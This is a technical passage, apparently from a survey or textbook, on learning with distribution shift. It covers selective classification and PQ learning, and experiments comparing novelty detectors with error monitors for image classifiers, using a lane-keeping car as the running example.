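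Rejectron also needs a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset, which is computationally intractable for many simple classes. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, show that a weaker subroutine is enough if the algorithm treats inputs with predicted label 0 and predicted label 1 separately. They illustrate why with lines through the origin of a plane. The training inputs are two opposite points, u and −u, and the new inputs also include v and −v, whose labels are undetermined. Every line through the origin splits both pairs, so none can separate the old pair from the new pair. But only one old point and one new point have predicted label 1, and a line can separate those two.

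### A novelty detector with an error guarantee

A second algorithm, URejectron, does not use the training labels. It looks for pairs of rules in the class that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many new ones, and rejects the inputs on which they disagree. It is in effect a novelty detector that works on a batch of inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove nearly the same guarantee as for Rejectron, and it holds for any labelling rule in the class and any classifier from the class that fits the training labels. Novelty limits error here because the class determines which kinds of novelty lead to rejection.

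URejectron ignores the training labels, which leads to unnecessary rejections. In the threshold example, thresholds at 2 and at 6 both give every training input the label 0, but they give 5.0 different labels. If many new inputs lie near 5.0, URejectron rejects them, while Rejectron accepts them because the training labels rule out both thresholds.

The batch is essential for catching repeated errors. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight lower-case handwritten letters. For one test set, they found a misclassified image of each letter and added 3,000 near-copies of it, each with one pixel slightly changed. A monitor that accepted the original would accept the copies too, since each looks just as ordinary. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain, failed on the copies for this reason. It did well on another test set, in which half the letters were capitals, rejecting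 46% of the images and misclassifying 0.8% of the rest. A much simplified URejectron, consisting only of a model trained to distinguish training images from new ones, could achieve low error on both test sets while rejecting few familiar letters.

### Why the rejection rate on new inputs has no general limit

PQ learning limits rejections under the training distribution P, but a car's passengers care about rejections under the distribution of new inputs, Q. No algorithm can guarantee that these are rare while also guaranteeing few errors. For example, if all the new inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and the training data don't determine their labels, the algorithm can rule out errors only by rejecting them.

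The rejection rate under Q is at most the rejection rate under P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. This distance, which is D_1, the excess for k = 1, is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if their supports are disjoint. If 30% of the new images show fog that was absent from training and the rest are distributed as before, the distance is 0.3. An algorithm that rejects 3% of familiar images then rejects at most 33% of the new ones.

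The bound is often loose. If all the new inputs lie between 5 and 6 in the threshold example, the distance is 1, so the bound allows Rejectron to reject everything, but it rejects nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a bound on rejections like the one for errors. Rejected inputs that are at most 20 times as common as before make up a share of all new inputs that is at most 20 times the rejection rate under P.

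### A fixed price for abstaining

Kalai and Kanade's work on optimal abstention limits a total penalty rather than each of the two rates. As in Chow's work, each error adds 1 to the total and each abstention adds a smaller amount, α. Given the labelled training data and a batch of new inputs, their algorithm chooses where to abstain so that the total is as low as possible under the least favourable labelling rule that fits the training data.

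In the threshold example, with 1,000 new inputs and α = 0.1, answering every input could give a loss of 300 if the true threshold is just above 0.4. Rejecting only the inputs between 0.4 and 0.5 gives a loss of 30 from abstentions and up to 20 from errors. Rejecting all 320 undetermined inputs gives a loss of 32 whichever rule is true, so the algorithm rejects them all. With a higher α, it would risk more errors.

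The expected cost per input is at most

α·D_1 + 2d·log₂(3n)/n.

With 100,000 training examples, α = 0.1 and the 30% share of fog, this bound is about 3.04% for thresholds, of which 3% comes from abstaining on the fog. If P and Q are the same, only the 0.04% remains, compared with limits of several per cent in PQ learning. Kalai and Kanade get this smaller bound because they do not separately limit rejections under P. They also prove a version in which the first part is α·D_k and the second part is multiplied by k. If no input becomes more than B times as common, choosing k = B removes the first part, so abstaining is unnecessary once there is enough training data.

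For the lane-keeping car, the linear regression result is more relevant than the classification result. It allows noisy training labels and measures the squared difference between the prediction and the average label for each input. But it requires the average offset to be a linear function of the inputs, which does not hold for raw pixels.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Klivans and colleagues simplify the decision further. In testable learning with distribution shift, an algorithm receives labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled new inputs, and either rejects the entire new distribution or accepts it and returns a classifier. Any classifier it returns must have a small error rate under Q, and the algorithm must accept if P and Q are the same. Both requirements hold with high probability, without any assumption about Q.

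One such test counts how many new inputs fall into the disagreement region and rejects the batch if there are too many. This fails when familiar inputs often fall into the region too, as in the example with 100 dimensions. Another test compares moments, which are averages of products of coordinates, such as the average of x₁·x₂². Suppose every rule in the class lies between two low-degree polynomials that are close to each other on average under P. If the moments of the new inputs match those of P, the polynomials are also close under Q, and a polynomial that fits the training labels must also fit the new ones. But the number of moments grows quickly, and 3,072 pixel values have about 3.7 trillion moments up to degree four.

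The requirement to accept applies only if the two distributions are identical, and the images a car takes on two different days never have identical distributions. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) points out that moment tests can reject a batch because of a tiny, harmless shift. The paper's tests also accept when the total variation distance is at most about as large as the permitted error. They check only that the averages of squared polynomials are not too many times larger under Q than under P, rather than requiring moments to match.

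A PQ learning algorithm is easy to turn into a batch test. The test runs the algorithm on the batch and rejects the whole batch if the algorithm rejects more than a fraction of, say, 2ε of the new inputs. If the batch passes, the classifier can be used on every input in it, with an error rate of at most about 3ε.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves the converse, that a batch test can be turned into a rule for rejecting single inputs. Suppose a test accepts batches of 1,000 inputs from P with probability 99% and batches of the same size from Q with probability 9%. Replacing the inputs from P with inputs from Q, one at a time, lowers the probability of acceptance by 90 percentage points over 1,000 steps, so at least one step lowers it by 0.09 points or more. At that step, the test is a very weak detector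 of whether a single input came from P or Q.

The algorithm combines many such weak detectors to divide the input space into regions. It uses the classifier that the batch test returns in regions where the test accepts, and rejects regions where new inputs are far more common than familiar ones. It can give any answer in regions where new inputs are very rare. Without assumptions about P, PQ learning is believed to be computationally intractable even for linear classifiers. If so, the result implies that batch testing is intractable too.

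Both tasks are easier if P has a convenient form, such as a normal distribution or the uniform distribution over strings of bits. The algorithm in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) first fits a classifier to the training data. It then looks for a polynomial that is much larger on average under Q than under P among inputs with the same predicted label. The region where the polynomial exceeds a suitable threshold is far more probable under Q than under P, so the algorithm rejects inputs there and searches again. If every rejected region is at least 20 times as probable under Q as under P, the algorithm rejects at most 5% of inputs from P in total, because the regions' probabilities under Q add up to at most 1.

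The algorithm looks for large ratios because requiring an exact match would be too strict. Suppose familiar inputs (P) are spread evenly from −1 to 1, new ones (Q) are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the classifier predicts 1 for inputs of 0 or more. The average prediction is 0.5 under P and 1 under Q, and no acceptable amount of rejection would make them equal. But no input is more than twice as common under Q as under P, so the error on new inputs is at most twice the training error.

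The reduction in computing time is large for some classes. For rules that are satisfied when at least one of s conditions holds, where each condition requires several bits to have given values, the exponent of the running time fell from roughly √s to (log s)². The inputs are still strings of independent random bits, unlike the pixels of an image.

### Extension to neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended batch testing to regression with small neural networks. When the algorithm accepts a batch, it returns a predictor whose root-mean-square error under Q is, in a certain sense, close to the best possible. If that error were 6 centimetres, at most 9% of the car's estimates could miss the 20-centimetre tolerance, because the average squared error would be 36 and each miss has a squared error above 400.

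The running time is polynomial for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units when the training inputs are bounded and not too unevenly distributed. For deeper networks with general units, its exponent contains k·√k·2^(t−1)/ε, where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer and t is the depth. With k = 10, t = 3 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,260, ignoring constants.

The algorithm also trains its own predictor by fitting polynomials, so it does not certify an already trained network such as LaneNet. It also requires some limit on extreme labels under Q. If one new input in a million had a label of 10,000 and the predictor output 0, this alone would cause a root-mean-square error of 10. Offsets within a lane satisfy this condition.

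### Errors that unlabelled data cannot exclude

All the guarantees so far for classes of rules require one rule in the class to be right under both distributions. If no rule is, the error bounds include Ben-David and colleagues' λ, which is the lowest sum of training error and new error that any single rule in the class achieves.

Klivans and colleagues prove that the error guarantee of any batch test must depend on λ. Suppose 10% of all images show a dashed yellow line, which means "open lane" in the training data. If the line keeps that meaning in the new data, λ is 0. If a change in the law makes it mean "closed lane", any single rule is wrong about these images either before or after the change, so λ is 10%. The images themselves stay the same, so P and Q are identical in both cases and the batch test must accept. A classifier that makes no errors in the first case is then wrong on 10%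 of images in the second. Measuring λ would require labels from the new distribution, for the same reason that accuracy is not identifiable without them.

For PQ learning, even a small λ can do much more damage. Suppose ten unusual road markings each appear in 1% of the training images, and the surveyors mislabelled every image of one of them, but nobody knows which. In a new city, every image shows one of the ten markings, each equally often. The correct rule disagrees with 1% of the training labels and makes no errors in the new city, so λ is 1%. If the classifier accepts all ten markings, it is wrong on 10% of the new images. Rejecting a marking adds 1 percentage point to the rejection rate on familiar images and reduces the expected error by 1 point, so the sum of the two rates stays at 10%.

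Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best rule may have an error rate of η under both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee that both rates stay below √(η/8). For η = 2%, this is 5%. Independent random mistakes in the labels are less harmful than systematic ones. Rejectron can still work if each label is wrong with probability below one half, but it needs many more training examples.

The iterative filtering algorithm has the sharpest known upper limit. Split λ into λ_P and λ_Q, the errors of the best joint rule under the two distributions, and let r be the permitted rejection rate on familiar inputs. The share of new inputs that the algorithm accepts and gets wrong is at most

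λ_Q + (λ_P + best training error)/r + ε.

For the road markings, λ_Q and the best training error are both 0, and λ_P is 1%. Ignoring ε, the limit is 10% if r is 10%, but 50% if r is 2%. An engineer who wants few false alarms on familiar roads therefore gets a much weaker guarantee on new ones.

Noise also rules out a guarantee that a classifier never errs. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) show that by abstaining on some inputs, a classifier can be as accurate as the best rule in the class on the rest, but that rule may often be wrong.

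### From a batch to a single camera frame

Although Rejectron learns from a batch, the rule it produces applies to single inputs. A car could collect unlabelled images for a week, compute the rule overnight and then apply it to each frame. The guarantee holds for new images from the same distribution Q, so it no longer applies when the weather changes. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to cover several new distributions at once by mixing samples from them, but the guarantee doesn't cover kinds of weather missing from the mixture. To cover nine kinds of weather as well as the training distribution, each error limit has to be ten times as strict, which takes about 100 times as much data.

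Some uses do not require a decision until the whole batch has arrived. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running a detector daily and flagging the rejected images for inspection. For the car, this could show which of yesterday's frames to label, but it would not help the controller, which would already have acted on them.

The class of rules is a greater obstacle, because nobody can state a small class that is certain to contain the rule mapping road images to offsets. A class of large neural networks might contain it, but such a class can usually fit the training labels while giving almost any labels to other images. Nearly every new image would then lie in the disagreement region, and Rejectron would reject nearly all of them even if nothing had changed.

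The error limits are also averages over Q, whereas a perception contract has to hold in every state. They bound the share of all new inputs that are accepted and then predicted wrongly. If a monitor rejects 90% of the frames in fog and the limit is 5%, the predictions may be wrong on half of the frames it accepts. The proofs also assume independent inputs. Nearby video frames are not independent, so a week of video contains far fewer useful examples than frames.

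Klivans and colleagues (2026) give a method for linear classifiers that needs no batch from Q. Before deployment, the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses, and it uses them to estimate the direction w of the true boundary. Suppose all inputs have length 1 and the estimate ŵ is within 0.01 of w. If |ŵ·x| is at least 0.02, w·x must have the same sign as ŵ·x, so the prediction is correct however unfamiliar x is. The learner then rescales the inputs that remain close to the boundary and repeats the procedure until it rejects only a small share of familiar inputs.

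The finished monitor scores each input by its distance from the decision boundary, so it is a confidence score rather than a novelty score. It could run on every frame. A driving simulator could supply true offsets for chosen road scenes, but the method needs them for arbitrary points in input space, and most arrays of pixel values do not show a road.

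## Experiments that compare novelty with error in trained networks

The theorems show that a novelty score can fail to reveal errors, but not how often this happens with real networks and images. Researchers can measure this by testing how well a monitor separates familiar images from novel ones, and how well it separates right predictions from wrong ones on the same images.

### The same monitors judged by two standards

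In 2022, Guérin and colleagues compared novelty with error using six monitors. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100. They tested each collection against nine sets of novel images, of which three contained unseen classes, three had altered brightness, sharpness or resolution, and three contained adversarial attacks. They used two networks per collection, which gave 54 tests.

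Two of the six monitors used the network's internal features. One computed a Mahalanobis distance, and the other, Outside-the-Box, flagged images whose features fell outside the boxes enclosing the training features. The remaining four used the network's class scores: the maximum softmax probability, the energy score, and a variant of each that first clips unusually large activations. All six depend on a network trained on labels, so the experiment does not cover novelty scores computed from pixels alone.

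The monitors ranked differently at catching errors than at finding novel images. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but had no such lead at finding novel images, so an engineer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could have passed it over. The benefit of clipping was also clearer when the goal was to catch errors. Outside-the-Box was not necessarily the best monitor, though, because a monitor can catch more errors simply by raising more alarms.

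Simple arithmetic explains much of what their simulated perfect detector missed. Suppose the test data contain equal numbers of familiar images and images from unseen classes. The network misclassifies every novel image, and the detector catches all of those errors but none of the errors on familiar images. If the network errs on a fraction e of familiar images, the detector therefore catches 1/(1 + e) of all errors. Dang and colleagues, who used the same pretrained networks, report that one architecture had accuracies of 93% on CIFAR-10, 88% on SVHN and 73% on CIFAR-100. With these accuracies, the detector would catch 93%, 89% and 79% of errors, respectively. Doubling the number of novel images would raise the CIFAR-100 figure to 88% without any change to the network or the detector.

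Guérin and colleagues also changed which images a monitor treats as normal. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and the features of these images often lay far from those of other images in their class. A box must be much larger to enclose them. Fitting Outside-the-Box only to correctly classified training images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%. The share of alarms that were real errors stayed at 68% after rounding, although a paired test detected a slight fall. The gain is small but consistent across the 54 tests. The method also requires labels to identify which training images to leave out.

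Every monitor except Outside-the-Box needed a threshold, and Guérin and colleagues used the one with the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of errors caught) and precision (the share of alarms that are real errors). A useless threshold can have a higher F1 than a useful one. If 80% of the images used for tuning are errors, a threshold that flags every image has a recall of 100%, a precision of 80% and an F1 of 0.89. A threshold that catches 85% of the errors with a precision of 90% has an F1 of 0.87.

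Dang and colleagues attribute the thresholds that rejected every input to such imbalances. As a remedy, they tried the geometric mean of recall and the share of correct predictions accepted, which is zero for a monitor that flags everything. Their 864 experiments combined 24 monitors, nine kinds of novelty and four ways of tuning. They tuned on familiar images alone or with one of three additions: the kind of novelty used in the test, the other eight kinds, or all nine.

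### Better novelty detection with worse error detection

A change in training can improve novelty detection while making errors harder to find. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, one with ordinary training and one with CutMix, which pastes a patch from one training image into another and mixes their labels. The CutMix network was better at recognizing handwritten digits as novel, but its maximum softmax probability was worse at ranking errors below correct predictions on familiar images. On a benchmark consisting only of digits, the CutMix network would have scored higher despite this weakness.

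Jaeger and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, had already objected to separating these tasks. They describe four research fields that each evaluate failure detection with their own metrics and baselines. They consider it unrealistic for most applications to assume that failures come only from shifts that alter the label, such as unseen classes, and never from shifts that preserve it, such as blur. Li, Sha and colleagues report that Jaeger and colleagues found that better OOD detection does not necessarily improve failure detection. Rabanser and Papernot cite the same study as finding that the maximum softmax probability, though simple, is often hard to beat.

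Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give every class the same probability on a collection of outlier images, can create errors. In a 2025 study of OOD detection, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without it. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most image sets from unseen classes, though not of handwritten digits. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of the familiar classes that were corrupted or came from a different source.

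In the table of four cases, such training moves images from "novel, predicted correctly" to "novel, predicted wrongly". A larger share of a novelty monitor's alarms would then coincide with errors, but only because the predictor had become worse.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, examined the effect of training on a larger scale. They tested 21 OOD detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, which differed only in training method. Up to 76.19% accuracy, the level reached by standard training, more accurate networks tended to be better at detecting novelty, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was −0.08. Over all 56 networks it was 0.04, so a network's accuracy on familiar images was almost no help in predicting how well it would support novelty detection.

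Krumpl and colleagues link the decline to strong regularization methods, including CutMix. These methods compress the network's features and narrow the range of its highest class scores, so familiar and novel images overlap more. Two detectors that modify the network's activations became much worse, while some others hardly changed.

They also examined whether OOD detectors merely pick out images that the network misclassifies. They calculated one AUROC for novel images against correctly classified familiar images, and another for novel images against misclassified familiar images. A detector that responded only to likely errors would do badly on the second comparison. In their view, a robust detector should do well on both.

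An error monitor also needs to separate right from wrong predictions on familiar images. A score can do well on all three comparisons if it ranks correctly classified familiar images lowest, misclassified familiar images in the middle and novel images highest. A perfect yes-or-no novelty detector has an AUROC of 1 in both comparisons with novel images, but only 0.5 between right and wrong predictions on familiar images.

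### Error-like scores as detectors of novelty

Li and colleagues tested whether scores based on a network's uncertainty or features could detect novel inputs, which is the reverse of the monitor's problem. Most of their novel images came from unseen classes, so the network's predictions on them had to be wrong. But they counted an alarm on a familiar image as a mistake even if the network's prediction was wrong.

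This changes the meaning of one of their main results. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, although the dataset records only one label. Networks were much less certain about these photographs than about other familiar ones, and uncertainty scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from other classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores therefore fail at novelty detection, but the uncertainty may be useful to an error monitor, because a network that answers "mouse" for a photograph of a keyboard and a mouse is wrong if the recorded label is "keyboard".

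High confidence on images from unseen classes is a failure by either standard. On photographs of striped textures, uncertainty scores did about as well as chance. A small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks with nearly the same confidence as it had for real trucks. Li and colleagues compared 14 larger networks trained or tested on ImageNet, setting each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. A monitor using the maximum softmax probability then accepted an average of 66.5% of the novel images. If the classes of these accepted images were truly absent from ImageNet, all of them were misclassified.

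Their language experiment used a BART model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same kind of threshold, four uncertainty scores accepted 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, which is about the rate for familiar pairs. They accepted 83% to 88% of pairs from QNLI, a dataset derived from questions and Wikipedia text. But accepting a novel pair was not necessarily a mistake. SNLI uses the same three answers as the training data, so BART may have judged many of its pairs correctly. The acceptance rate therefore does not show how many errors a monitor would have missed.

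Li and colleagues also investigated why feature distances fail. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, which a real detector could not do because it would not have the novel images. Even this classifier could not clearly separate ImageNet from the harder collections. They call the remaining error irreducible for every method that uses the features, but that claim is too strong because a linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary. A curved boundary could still separate a cluster of novel images surrounded by familiar ones.

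In another test, they kept only the feature directions that best distinguished the familiar images from one novel collection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, for one network, the directions that helped to detect ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect textures or photographs of plants and animals. The features contained the useful information, but selecting it required knowing which novelty to expect.

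Larger networks with more training data were better at distinguishing novel images from familiar ones. The table gives the share of novel images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. ViT-G/14 DINOv2 is a very large network pretrained on images from the internet. The highest class score is the network's largest output before conversion to probabilities.

| Novel images | Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-G/14 DINOv2 |
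|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | Maximum softmax probability | 77.4% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet-OOD | Highest class score | 80.4% | 44.8% |
| Textures | Maximum softmax probability | 66.2% | 48.0% |
| Textures | Highest class score | 54.4% | 34.4% |

The improvement is large, but even the best combination accepts about a third of the textures. The two networks also differ in architecture and training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of size.

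An extra class for novel inputs worked only when its training examples resembled the novel inputs in the test. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Estimating uncertainty about the network's parameters had a different weakness. That uncertainty shrinks as familiar training data accumulate, and in their experiment novelty detection got worse as it shrank. More data from familiar roads would lead such a monitor to give all images lower novelty scores, including images unlike anything on those roads.

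### Noise, capacity and shift varied separately

These comparisons do not separate the causes of error. Rabanser and Papernot varied model capacity, distribution shift and label noise in separate experiments. They measured the gap between a selective classifier's accuracy and the oracle's, summed over all levels of coverage, and averaged most results over five training runs. They used confidence scores, so their experiments do not test novelty scores directly.

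To vary capacity, they compared a straight-line classifier with a small neural network on a synthetic dataset of two crescent-shaped classes. They also trained a simple convolutional network, ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of 196 kinds of car. More expressive models came closer to the oracle. These gains are on familiar inputs, where a perfect novelty detector would flag no errors.

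To study shift, they sheared, rotated and moved the crescents, applied artificial corruptions to CIFAR-10 images, and tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital. The gap to the oracle grew as the shifts became more severe. Abstaining on uncertain inputs therefore worked less well as the inputs became less familiar, which is a good reason to look for another signal.

To test label noise, Rabanser and Papernot scattered the points of the two crescents until the classes overlapped. The gap grew with the noise. Scattering the points changes the inputs as well as the uncertainty of their labels, so it could also change how a novelty score relates to error. This relation can be calculated in a simpler example, where two equally common classes have normally distributed inputs on a line, with centres two units apart and a standard deviation of σ. The best classifier divides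 the classes at the midpoint, and its confidence grows with distance from that point. The results for three of the noise levels they used are as follows.

| σ | Error rate | AUROC of a density-based novelty score | AUROC of the confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.1% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.66 | 6.5% | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 25% | 0.29 | 0.71 |

With little noise, few inputs fall between the classes, so errors occur on rare inputs, which get high novelty scores. At σ = 1.5 the classes overlap so much that inputs are most common at the midpoint, where both labels are equally likely. The novelty score is then lowest where errors are most likely. An experiment could therefore suggest that error rises with novelty when the classes are well separated, and that it falls with novelty when there is more noise.

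Rabanser and Papernot also compared groups of images with different amounts of disagreement among human annotators, using the additional labels in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. The classifier was further from the oracle on the noisier groups. But images that confuse people may also confuse networks, so this comparison does not cleanly separate noise from misfit.

Finally, they compared ways of improving the confidence score on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's class scores by the same constant, made the probabilities more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five independently trained networks reduced the gap the most.

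With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence, though rarely by much. In one example, an image with class scores of −2, −3 and −3 has a confidence of 57.6%, and another with scores of 0, −0.1 and −3 has a confidence of 51.2%. Dividing the scores by 3 changes the confidences to 41.1% and 42.8%, so the second image ranks higher.

### Where novelty adds to confidence

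A novelty score is most useful when a network is confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs. In the invented example of 10,000 camera images, suppose a confidence monitor catches 130 of the 190 errors on familiar images but only 80 of the 200 on novel ones, for a total of 210 of the 390 errors, or 54%. A perfect novelty detector alone catches the 200 errors on novel images. Used together, so that either can raise an alarm, the two monitors catch 330 errors, or 85%, but they also raise false alarms on the 300 novel images with correct predictions.

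If the confidence monitor already caught 190 of the 200 novel errors, the novelty detector would catch only 10 more, with up to 300 extra false alarms. The value of combining the two monitors therefore depends on how much their misses overlap.

Li and colleagues found both situations in practice. They added a normalized Mahalanobis distance to a normalized maximum softmax probability. For several networks, the sum detected textures better than either score alone, so the feature distance must have identified some novel images that the confidence score missed. The networks' predictions on these images were also wrong, since the textures came from unseen classes. On ImageNet-OOD and on the photographs of plants and animals, the sum had no clear advantage. A more elaborate combination, ViM, did not consistently beat the single scores either.

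Li, Sha and colleagues kept the scores separate. Their monitor accepts a prediction only if the OOD score classifies the image as familiar and the confidence score exceeds a threshold. They tested this on OpenOOD, a standard collection of OOD benchmarks, and counted a decision as successful if the monitor accepted a correctly classified familiar image. Using both scores instead of one brought notable gains when the novel images were very different from the familiar ones, but only marginal ones when they were similar.

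Part of the advantage comes from the method of evaluation. Li, Sha and colleagues report the highest F1 score over all pairs of thresholds. Setting one threshold low enough to accept everything leaves the monitor with only the other score, so the best pair can never do worse than the better of the two scores alone. The search also uses the labels of the evaluation images, including which ones are novel. A car's engineer would have to fix both thresholds in advance, and the results of Dang and colleagues show how badly a monitor can perform with even one threshold fixed that way.

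Their measure also counts every accepted novel image as an error. This is correct for unseen classes, but for the lane-keeping car the measure would count an accurate offset estimate in fog as an error. An engineer evaluating a combined monitor for the car would need to check each estimate against the 20-centimetre tolerance, whether or not the image was novel.

### What the choice of test images decides

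The researchers chose the shifts in all of these experiments. Detectors can succeed on any number of chosen collections even if a theorem shows that every detector fails on some distribution, because the collections may not include that distribution. A detector's failure on one collection doesn't prove the theorem either, because another detector might succeed there. For instance, detection improved considerably when Li and colleagues selected feature directions using the novel images.

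The novelty of the test images can itself be uncertain. When Li and colleagues compared 54 networks, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images, though their accuracy on familiar images was almost the same. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already learned from similar or identical images. Their results are therefore weak evidence about images unlike any in the training data.

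A benchmark can also combine shifts that affect predictions very differently. In tests on CIFAR-10 networks, *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that novelty scores for different kinds of novel images overlapped heavily, even though each kind was easy to tell from familiar images on average. Images altered by FGSM, an adversarial attack, and images that were only flipped both had scores closer to those of familiar images than handwritten digits did. FGSM is designed to cause errors, whereas flipping leaves the object in the picture unchanged. If both kinds of image get similar scores, a monitor can't use the score to reject only the kind that misleads the network.

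Ferreira and colleagues recommend that engineers derive the test conditions from a safety analysis of the system and test every threat the analysis identifies, since a monitor may detect one threat and miss another. For a car, the threats might include a faulty camera, snow, an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter clothes when the network was trained on summer images. The list should also include errors on familiar inputs, because the best ImageNet classifier they cite was right on only about 91% of ordinary test images.

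Most of the numbers above come from classifiers tested on unseen classes, where every novel input produces an error. A lane offset has no unseen classes, so results for changes in brightness or blur are more relevant to the car. Dean and Recht's simulations are more relevant still. A novelty score could have flagged the moment their drone left its training area. But a score based only on position would have been low where their car failed, because only the car's headings were unfamiliar there.
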